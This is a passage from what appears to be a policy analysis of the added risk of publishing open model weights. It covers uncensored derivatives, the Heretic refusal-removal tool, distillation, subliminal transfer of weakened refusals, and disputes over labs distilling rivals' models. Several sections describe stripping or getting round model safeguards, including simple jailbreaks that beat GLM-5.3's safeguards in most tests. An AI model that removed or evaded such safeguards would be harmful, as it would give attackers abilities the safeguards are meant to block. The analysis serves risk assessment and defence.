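The number of users matters much less when even the most dangerous version of a model can't carry out an attack. No model in OpenAI's study could break into the simulated networks unaided, so a thousand people using gpt-oss would have got no further than one person. But this reassurance depends on models being weak in absolute terms, and OpenAI expected that even small open models might eventually reach its High capability level. If a model is capable of real attacks, its developer can only argue that other models are equally capable, and the number of users then matters a great deal.

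### Harms that nobody tested

A worst-case test also covers only the kinds of harm that the developer chose. OpenAI altered gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity, and Thinking Machines tested its no-refusal variants on weapons and cyber tasks. These priorities are sensible because the possible damage is so large, but neither test covered sexual content, and the best-documented harm from derivatives is sexual imagery of real women and children.

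The developer of an open image model could build a version that makes sexual images and confirm that it works. This would show that the harm is possible, which is already well known. The number of victims depends on how many people will make such versions and whose faces they will use, which the test would not measure.

### What a safety margin can repair

A developer can allow for later improvements by setting the test limit well below the level it considers dangerous. If it would never publish a model whose worst version completes more than 50 hacking tasks, it might set the limit at 35. This leaves room for better training methods, new tools and later merges, as long as together they add no more than 15 tasks.

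The developer can base the margin on experience, for example by applying today's methods and tools to the weights of a model it published two years ago and measuring how far the score has risen. Tse and colleagues also favour stricter thresholds for open models but do not say how much stricter. A margin is also only as credible as the limit it is applied to, which is one reason METR wanted OpenAI to let outsiders examine its thresholds.

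A margin on capability helps much less with harms that nobody tested, because there is no score to apply it to. The margin can partly allow for the number of users. If derivatives double the number of attempted attacks, halving the chance that each attempt succeeds keeps the expected number of successes the same. But to know whether to allow for twice as many attempts or ten times as many, the developer needs an estimate of how far the derivatives will spread.

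### What retesting can repair

Retesting is most useful while the developer still controls the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever there is a material change, such as in training methods, the model's ability to use tools or the release plan. A staged release leaves time for this. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. If a partner had found a better way to draw out dangerous abilities, the company could still have kept the weights private.

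A retest after publication can correct the assessment, but it can't undo the release. If a new tool turns out to make Alder's two-year-old weights dangerous, the developer can warn hospitals, ask hubs to remove the worst derivatives and set a stricter limit for its next model. But anyone who has already downloaded Alder can still use the new tool with it.

Running the same capability test again would not reveal that 50 more people are attacking hospitals. The developer would have to look at downloads, applications and reports of crime to find that out.

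## Would similar derivatives have appeared without the release?

If an ordinary model had not been released, people would probably have made many similar derivatives from other open models. People who make uncensored models use whatever open models they can get, and several of similar ability are usually available. A release is harder to replace if it is clearly the most capable open model, is the first with a particular ability to run on home computers, handles a new kind of media, or is much easier to adapt than its rivals. Nobody seems to have measured how often people would switch to another model, although the data for a first attempt exists.

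### The substitution argument

Someone who wants a model that never refuses usually doesn't care which company trained the original. If Alder's developer had kept it private, older open models would still have been available, and their refusals are easy to remove too. The hobbyist who made Alder-Uncensored would have started from another base (the model a derivative is made from), and the people who used Alder-Uncensored would have used that derivative instead.

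The makers seem willing to switch base models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the 10a Labs survey, describes an account called MuXodious that published uncensored versions of 72 families of base models in 79 days. Prolific makers also use base models from different countries. 83% of MuXodious's bases are Western, while 61% of those used by huihui-ai are Chinese. Venice.ai sells uncensored versions of a French model and a Chinese one.

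A maker who works through every available base model would not produce an extra model to replace Alder-Uncensored. Without the release, MuXodious would have covered 71 families instead of 72. The effect on harm depends on whether the people who would have used the missing model would settle for one of the others, and the survey contains little information about those people.

### A new tool and a jump in output

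The clearest jump in the output of uncensored models that *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports followed a new tool, Heretic, rather than a new base model. Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the next four and a half months. If the supply depended mainly on particular releases, output should jump when a popular new base model comes out.

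Makers used Heretic for 132 originals in its first month, 55.5% of that month's output. The number of accounts producing uncensored models grew from about 640 to at least 1,055. Heretic's users were also less likely to stop after one model (48.7%, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning).

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it accounted for about 54% of output throughout, as it did in early 2026, makers were still producing about 155 originals a month by other means, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may be unlabeled Heretic models, since 38% of all the originals in the survey have no tool listed. The earlier average also covers 22 months, so monthly output may already have been well above 89 by October 2025.

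There is no comparison group, such as a set of models that Heretic couldn't process. New base models came out during the same months, and interest in local AI may have been growing anyway. The labels are good evidence that many makers adopted Heretic, but they don't show how many would otherwise have used an older method.

A tool like Heretic makes an uncensored version of Alder almost certain to appear soon after release, because making one takes a single command. But it also makes Alder easier to replace, because the same command works on many other models.

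### New output or a new source?

The 10a Labs survey also found that Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since varied between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80% of the repositories built on Chinese models. 10a Labs attributes the increase to availability, since Qwen is widely used, rather than to a preference for Chinese models.

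The share of derivatives based on Chinese models can rise whether they replace Western-based derivatives completely or not at all. Suppose makers publish 100 repositories in a quarter, 99 of them based on Western models. If the total stays at 100 and the Chinese share rises to 55%, the number of Western-based repositories falls to 45, so Chinese models have mostly replaced Western ones. If makers instead publish 99 Western-based repositories and 121 Chinese-based ones, the Chinese share is also 55%, but the total has more than doubled and the number of Western-based repositories hasn't changed.

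The total did grow, reaching 879 to 1,077 uploads a month by early 2026, including compressed copies. At most about half of these were based on Chinese models, which leaves more than 400 a month based on Western models, compared with an average of about 270 a month over the whole survey. The number based on Western models therefore rose even though their share had fallen by about half.

This means that a fixed group of makers didn't simply move from Llama to Qwen. But it doesn't show that Qwen caused the growth, because the early 2026 figures also include the effect of Heretic. Without Qwen, the newcomers might have used Heretic on Llama or Google's Gemma.

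### How to measure substitution

An event study could give a better answer. It compares the change after an event with the change over the same period in a group that the event didn't affect. Here the event would be the public release of a model's weights.

Suppose makers publish 40 uncensored models a month in Alder's size range before its release and 60 a month afterwards, 35 of them based on Alder. Over the same period, output based on much smaller models, where no important release occurred, rises from 100 to 110 a month. If Alder's size range would have grown at the same rate, then:

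expected output without Alder = 40 × (110 / 100) = 44

net addition = 60 − 44 = 16

In an invented example, people publish 35 uncensored versions of Alder a month, but the monthly total of uncensored models from all bases is only 16 higher than expected without Alder's release. The other 19 (54%) replaced models that people would have made from other bases. To make this estimate for real models, a research team could use 10a Labs' data, which include the publication dates of repositories and the national origin of the base model for about 94% of them. The team would have to add the exact base model and its size.

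If some makers abandoned small models to work on Alder, output based on small models, the comparison group, would grow more slowly than it would have without Alder, and the study would overstate what Alder added. New models also come out so often that their effects overlap, so the team would need to combine dozens of releases. It should repeat the calculation for dates with no important release, to check that the method doesn't find effects where there are none.

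Delays between a model's launch and the release of its weights offer another test. Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During such a delay, people who make derivatives know about the new model but can't modify it. If they stop working on other models and wait, the new model's derivatives are partly replacing ones they would have made anyway. But two weeks is short, and few hobbyists can run a model as large as GLM-5.3, so delays to smaller models would be more informative.

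Counting models is only a first step, because most uncensored models have few users. The same study could also measure downloads or the number of new applications that depend on each model. The closest existing evidence is the jump in deepfake variants after the release of the image model Flux, but it has no comparison group either.

### How close are the alternatives?

Users are more likely to accept another model if it is about as good. The most common comparison is between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that the best open models averaged four months behind in general ability from January to May 2026. In hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight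 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on different tests.

A closed model is a poor substitute as a base for derivatives, because outsiders can't alter or copy its weights. Some criminals could get similar help by evading a closed model's safeguards, and that harm belongs in the no-release case. But for derivatives, how the released model compares with other open models matters more than how it compares with closed ones.

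Raschka gives scores on a general index for 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Amazon's Ergo scored 323. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, makers of derivatives had already had access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a base 14 points better, for four weeks. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2, these makers would gain a base 31 points better than any they have now.

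Open models from different companies often score almost the same. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 came out within eleven weeks in the winter of 2025–26. Epoch AI scores them at 146.5, 148.2 and 146.6, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between them. In September 2026, closed models held the top four places in a ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and open models held the next four. If any one of these companies had withheld its model, makers of derivatives would still have had a base model of about the same general ability.

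Models with similar general scores can still differ in one dangerous skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared two open models released about a month apart. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack, but an attacker limited to GLM-5.2 would still have had a weaker tool.

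### When there is no good substitute

Similar derivatives are least likely to have appeared anyway when a release is the most capable open model for the harm in question. GLM-5.3 is the best recent example. Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws, so its lead in hacking could be larger than its general ability suggests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model significantly increases the hacking capability available to malicious actors. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but they also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open model.

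In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. But uncensored versions may add little to the risk of this release, because Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the published model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

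An open model can lose its lead over other open models quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model when it came out in June 2026. Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. A release in such a sequence mainly makes a capability available sooner. If Alder's derivatives caused extra break-ins at a rate of four a year until a similar model appeared three months later, they would add one break-in in total.

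That calculation assumes the later model would have come out on the same date without Alder. A rival that published its model to keep up with Alder, or trained it on Alder's outputs, might otherwise have released it later or not at all. In that case, Alder also contributed to the harm people do with the rival's model.

A model can also lack a substitute because it is the first with its level of ability that runs on a home computer. About 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and ordinary graphics cards. Suppose a quantized Alder is the first model that can complete a long attack while running on a gaming computer. Much larger open models might already do the same on a server, but someone with only a gaming computer who won't rent a server can't switch to them. The relevant alternatives are models that fit the same machine,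 and Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that such models might take up to a year to match the best ones.

An open model in a new modality (a new kind of input or output) may have no substitute. Before capable open image models existed, someone who wanted to fine-tune one to produce a particular person's face had no suitable base model, and a better text model would not have helped. Photo-editing software and closed services were alternatives, but neither offered a private, reusable model of that person. Later releases can also add to the harm, even though people already have a model to fine-tune. When Flux came out, for example, they could already fine-tune Stable Diffusion.

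Two models with similar abilities may differ in how easy or cheap they are to use. UK AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with GLM-5.2, an attacker could make 38 with DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek V4-Pro is less capable at hacking, so its lower price doesn't make it more dangerous, but an assessor who compared only test scores would miss a difference that matters to someone choosing a tool. Such an assessor would also miss that one model is easier to fine-tune or appears in a popular catalogue.

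### "Already downloadable"

Thinking Machines relied partly on substitution, arguing that people could already download models as strong as Inkling in the dangerous areas it had tested. For a model that isn't at the frontier, this is a good argument, because the older models will remain available whatever the company does, and the 10a Labs survey suggests that makers of derivatives will use them. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier.

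The argument is stronger for models that people can already download than for models that a rival has promised, because plans can change. Mozilla's ranking puts models with promised but unpublished weights in a separate category. A comparable model should also be similarly capable in the dangerous skill itself, on similar hardware, at a similar cost and after similar alteration. If an older model meets all these conditions, most of the harm from the new model's derivatives would probably have happened anyway.

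Critics reply that a stronger base improves every later derivative, because an uncensored fine-tune keeps most of its base's abilities. Even if makers would publish 338 uncensored models a month with or without a release, the release could make those models more dangerous.

In the hospital example, 300 people cause 6 break-ins a year with Alder's derivatives because 1% of their attempts succeed. Suppose that all 300 would have used an older model's derivatives if Alder had stayed private. If the older derivatives had worked equally well, the attackers would still have caused 6 break-ins, and Alder's derivatives would add none. If only 0.5% of attempts had succeeded, the attackers would have caused 3, so Alder's derivatives would add 3 even though every attacker had a substitute.

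Improvements of about this size do occur between releases. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice that of the previous model, according to the 日本時事新聞 report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A doubled test score might not double the number of successful attacks. But anyone who fine-tunes, quantizes or merges GLM-5.3 starts from that higher level, and so will people who later modify it with tools that don't exist yet.

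The reply applies only to releases that are better than the existing bases in some way that matters for misuse. It is a serious objection to the argument that a model like GLM-5.3 can be published because others are already available. It has much less force against publishing Ergo, at least on general ability, because Ergo is a weaker base than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

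## How much of a model passes into other models through its outputs?

Distilling Alder requires only its outputs, whereas fine-tuning, quantizing or merging it requires its weights. Distillation can give a much smaller model most of its teacher's skill at tasks such as mathematics. It can also pass on unwanted traits, including weakened refusals, mainly when the teacher and the student began as the same model. Developers also distil closed models, so only part of what a student can do should count toward the risk of releasing its teacher's weights.

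### How distillation works

The small firm that distils Alder into its own 7-billion-weight model starts from an existing base model, because a few hundred thousand answers are far too little text to teach a model language from scratch. The firm collects prompts, runs them through Alder and usually discards wrong or garbled answers. For each remaining prompt, a training program adjusts the base model's weights to make Alder's answer more likely.

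Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For a prompt x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the program tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here p is the student's probability for the next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The loss is zero only if the student assigns a probability of 1 to every token in Alder's answer.

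This method uses only the text of the answer. At each position, though, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the text contains just one of them. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can read all the probabilities and train the student to match them:

loss at one position = sum over all tokens v of p_T(v) · log[p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. Suppose Alder gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If Alder's answer contains the first token, the loss on the text is −log 0.4, or 0.92, which carries no information about the other two. The loss on the full probabilities is 0.18, and it reaches zero only when all three numbers match Alder's. A very large number of sampled answers would reveal the same proportions, but the full probabilities reveal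 them at every token.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses a variant of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its token probabilities at each position, so the student gets corrections to its own output. Closed providers usually return only text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so methods that use the teacher's full probabilities generally need an open teacher.

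The student contains none of Alder's weights, so a model hub lists it under its own base model, and the student's maker decides whether to mention the teacher on its page. Casper and colleagues describe techniques that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights, but these would not detect Alder in a student built on another company's base model.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned six smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, using only the text of 800,000 samples generated with R1. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of these smaller models and other models solved in a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a test of advanced science (GPQA Diamond) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

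| Model | Weights | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student based on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same base, no teacher | 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Student based on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student based on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not public | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

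The largest Qwen student scored 91% as high as R1 in mathematics and 87% as high in the other two subjects, with less than a twentieth as many weights. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 16 gigabytes, compared with 336 for R1, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. Distillation can therefore widen access much further than quantization alone.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-weight base through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct answers and no teacher supplies examples. This version is a more useful baseline for estimating what the teacher added than the students' scores before distillation, which the paper does not give. The distilled version scored 26 percentage points higher in mathematics, 17 in programming and only 7 in science. One plausible reason for the smaller gap in science is that R1's answers mostly show how to work through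 a problem, whereas science questions also require facts that the base model may lack.

The transfer can be uneven. The smallest student solved three times as many mathematics problems as GPT-4o but did much worse in science and programming. If a student of Alder does well in mathematics, an assessor can't assume that it is equally good at breaking into networks.

These scores are low by 2026 standards, but developers still use the technique. Inkling's later training, for example, began with data from open models including Kimi K2.5, although Raschka reports that most of the computing power at that stage went into reinforcement learning.

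### Do dangerous skills pass on too?

There is less evidence about dangerous skills. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that open models trained on a well-guarded model's permitted answers closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between themselves and an unrestricted frontier model. A teacher model's refusals therefore reduce, but don't eliminate, what a student model gains.

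Kimi K3 may be an example of refusals limiting what a student model learns. It does well on standard tests but trails the leading US models at turning software flaws into attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its Claude models would contain few examples of that skill. UK AISI tested the US models with such filters off, so it measured abilities that outsiders could hardly have captured by collecting answers. The distillation explanation is speculative because it assumes that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, distilled Claude. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training Kimi K3 to hack.

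If the explanation is right, an open-weight teacher is more worrying. Nobody can filter the outputs of Alder-Uncensored, so a student could learn from examples of anything Alder can do.

### Traits that pass through harmless text

A student model can also pick up traits that no reader would notice in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to favour cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer containing anything besides numbers, train a fresh copy of the same model on the rest and ask the copy for its favourite animal. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that in a version with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers choosing cats rose from 3.1% to 91.1%. It was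 2.9% when the numbers came from an ordinary teacher.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the models' shared starting point. If two models begin with the same weights, training one on the other's outputs tends to move its weights toward the other's, whatever the outputs are about. If they are right, the effect should disappear between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports that prediction, since preferences for three animals did not pass in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model family.

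Tang and colleagues ran far more trials, on small models, and found a weak effect even between unrelated ones. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group, and their median increase was 35 percentage points. When one model was from the Pythia family and the other from OLMo, 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points. This is more than chance would produce but would rarely matter in practice. Tang and colleagues also found that having students match the teacher's full probabilities passed on preferences more consistently, and with less training, than having them imitate sampled numbers. Publishing weights gives others access to those probabilities, so it makes a model's unwanted traits easier to transfer, as well as its skills.

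Training data made of ordinary prose may pass traits between model families better than data made of numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases from one model family to another. None of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data.

A preference for cats is harmless, but refusals can weaken in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teachers, collected their answers to harmless prompts and trained copies of the original models on those answers. They then put 100 harmful requests to each student and calculated:

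transfer ratio = (increase in the student's compliance) / (increase in the teacher's compliance)

The most heavily altered Qwen teacher complied with 92% of the harmful requests, up from 4% before it was altered. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. The student's increase of 54 percentage points was 0.61 times the teacher's increase of 88. For Llama 2, the highest such ratio was 0.32. A Llama teacher that complied with 45% of the requests had almost no effect on its student.

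These results come from models with 7 billion weights and from students that shared their teacher's base model. They may also depend on the training method. König and colleagues used a form of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. One student chose wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13.0% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did see transfer in a small Pythia model after training all its weights, so the effect can occur without LoRA. But it looks too fragile for an assessor to assume that every student of an uncensored model will lose its refusals.

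As with quantization, the people at risk are those who distil a model for innocent reasons, since attackers can simply download Alder-Uncensored. A firm might collect medical notes from an uncensored fine-tune, find nothing wrong with them, and use them to train a copy of Alder. That copy could still refuse fewer harmful requests than the original, and the firm would learn this only by testing it.

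### Developers distil closed models too

Defenders of open release can object that keeping a model closed doesn't prevent distillation. US companies and officials have spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese developers of distilling closed models on a large scale.

The dispute goes back to 2024, when, according to the law and national security website Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. When R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee. Yusuf Mahmood quotes the memo in written testimony to the same committee. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling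 models*).

In its paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledges that web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but says it did not deliberately add such answers in the last phase of training its base model. This limited claim is plausible because people post chatbot answers all over the web. Some of a model's outputs therefore reach other models without anyone setting out to distil it.

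Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the most detailed account, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic used network addresses and other account data to attribute over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million more responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning, which named these four companies along with StepFun and Z.ai, according to the news site MeriTalk.

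China's Ministry of Commerce called US allegations of distillation groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use, so calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no proof that Moonshot had distilled US models to make Kimi K3 and pointed to its technical innovations. Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had done so (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

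The ministry is right that distillation is common practice, and Anthropic itself calls it a widely used and legitimate method. But that doesn't address the charge that these companies used false accounts. Anthropic's figures are specific enough to make large-scale collection credible, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and outsiders can't check its records.

It is much less clear how much the accused companies gained. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to train the models it distilled from R1, while MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times the size of that training set. An exchange may be longer or shorter than a training sample, so the comparison is rough. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, barred its researchers from distilling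 rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that a large company benefits from distillation but can manage without it.

### What a closed provider can still limit

A closed model can also be distilled, but its provider keeps several forms of control that it would give up by publishing the weights.

| | Closed teacher | Open teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The provider can check and ban accounts | Anyone with suitable hardware can run it |
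| Volume | The provider can cap requests and look for suspicious patterns | Only hardware and time limit it |
| Dangerous requests | Filters block many of them | An uncensored copy answers them |
| Training signal | Text, sometimes with a few probabilities | Text and all the probabilities |
| After misuse comes to light | The provider can stop further collection | Nobody can stop it |

None of these controls is reliable. Anthropic describes resellers who spread requests over many accounts and replace any that it bans, including one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out that a developer can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct collection. Providers also cannot take back answers that someone has already saved.

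The controls make distillation harder and can give warning of it. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's distillation before MiniMax released the model it was training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also set up a joint effort against distillation, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

An open release therefore makes the most difference to people who couldn't easily distil a closed model. A large company can pay resellers for access to Claude, which is a better teacher than any open model. A small criminal group may lack the money and contacts to do this, but it can rent a server and run Alder for as long as it likes.

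### The teacher's share of the risk

Besides the teacher's outputs, the maker of a student model needs a base model, prompts and computing power, and often adds further training. As with other derivatives, the teacher's contribution is the expected harm with the student minus the expected harm with whatever its maker would have built without that teacher.

The R1 results show how much this subtraction can matter. The 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6 in mathematics, while the same base model scored 47.0 after reinforcement learning alone. R1 therefore added about 26 points for a maker who could have run that training. DeepSeek warns that such training takes enormous computing power, so many makers would have ended up with a weaker model, and R1 added more for them. The same reasoning applies to break-ins, although test scores don't measure harm. Suppose one of the 6 hospital break-ins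 with Alder's derivatives involves a distilled student. If the student's maker would otherwise have used an older open teacher, and people would have caused 0.7 break-ins with the resulting model, Alder's contribution through that student is 0.3 break-ins.

The developer of the student's base model should do the same calculation for its own release. As with a merge, the two contributions may add up to more than the actual harm, because the student needed both models.

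A developer could estimate its model's contribution as a teacher before release. It could distil Alder into one copy of a popular small base model and the best existing open teacher into another, using the same prompts and computing power for both. Testing the two students on dangerous tasks and on refusals would show what Alder adds, because only the teacher would differ. The developer should use the full-probability method where it can, since outsiders will be able to use it after release. The test wouldn't cover students of students, and König and colleagues leave open whether weakened refusals build up over repeated rounds.

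For a model of middling ability, the difference will usually be small, because better open and closed teachers are available. It could be large for a model like GLM-5.3, which was better at hacking than other open models when it came out. Closed models can match that skill, but their filters block many of the answers a student would need to learn it.

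## What happens when related models form the baseline for the next release?

A model distilled from Alder soon joins the models people can already download, so another company should include that student in its baseline when assessing what its own release would add. A baseline can contain the new model's teacher, or students of the developer's earlier models. Neither makes the comparison wrong, because criminals can use a model whatever its ancestry. But a small margin over related models can hide how much one developer's releases have added over the years. And if a student does better on tests than in practice, the baseline will look stronger than it is.

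### Inkling and its teacher

In Inkling's model card, Thinking Machines Lab compares Inkling with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one of the open models that supplied data for its early fine-tuning. The company did not start from anyone else's weights, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* points out, so Inkling is related to Kimi K2.5 only through that model's outputs. The lab concludes that Inkling adds no material uplift beyond what open models already offer.

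The card has no scores for dangerous tasks, but its general scores show how much the choice of baseline matters.

| Test (% correct) | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions | 87.2 | 87.9 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| Expert questions in many fields | 29.7 | 29.4 | 40.1 | 35.9 |
| Software repair | 54.3 | 50.7 | 62.1 | 55.4 |
| Command-line tasks | 63.8 | 51.3 | 82.7 | 64 |
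| Short factual questions | 43.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 57.0 |

Inkling would still trail this baseline without Kimi K2.5, because GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro beats it in every row. Thinking Machines doesn't name its other teachers, so DeepSeek's model could be one of them. GLM-5.2 probably isn't, since it came out only about a month before Inkling. Raschka warns that small gaps in these scores are hard to interpret because the test set-ups differ, but GLM-5.2's 19-point lead on command-line tasks isn't small.

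There is less published evidence for images. The only open models with image scores in the card are Kimi K2.5 and its successor, Kimi K2.6. On one test of questions about images, they scored 75.0% and 79.0%, and Inkling scored 73.5%. An assessor who excluded the Kimi models would have no other open model in the card to compare with Inkling on images. For audio, the card gives no scores for any other open model. Other open models do handle images and sound, so the missing scores don't suggest that Inkling is dangerous.

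It is hard to say how much Inkling's teacher models influenced it. Their data took up only a small fraction of the computing power in later training, but computing power is a poor measure of influence, since models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained a great deal from only 800,000 samples. Comparing Inkling with a version trained without the teachers' data would settle the question. Inkling and Kimi K2.5 do differ in at least one important way, which is how often they refuse requests about weapons and violence. Inkling scored 78.0% on a test of this, and Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1%.

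Even if Inkling learned most of its skills from Kimi K2.5, that would not make the company's conclusion false, because Kimi K2.5 is still on the hubs and Inkling would be likely to add little to what it already offers. Shared descent does weaken the claim that several companies have reached this level independently and that any one company's release hardly matters. Kimi K2.5 is also the basis of a coding model from the software company Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K2.5 private, both Cursor's model and Inkling might have been weaker or later. More related models may follow, because Thinking Machines recommends the smaller Inkling-Small for generating training data for other models.

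### gpt-oss and DeepSeek

OpenAI may have had the opposite problem with gpt-oss, which it compared against a baseline that may have included models distilled from its own closed models. One of the three open models in that baseline came from DeepSeek, which OpenAI has accused of distilling its models.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* confirms that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with R1, but the accusation that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models is unproven. The accusation was also about the first version of R1, whereas OpenAI tested a later one. Distillation from OpenAI's models may have made R1 more capable, and so made gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison, but this has not been established.

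On some tests, an assessor could leave DeepSeek out of the baseline and reach the same conclusion. When OpenAI tested tacit laboratory knowledge, the most dangerous version of gpt-oss did about as well as Kimi K2. On long written answers about biological threats, it scored within the margin of error of all three open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.

The problem could affect SecureBio's tests more, because the only other open model they included was DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek did learn from OpenAI's models, the tests included no unrelated open model.

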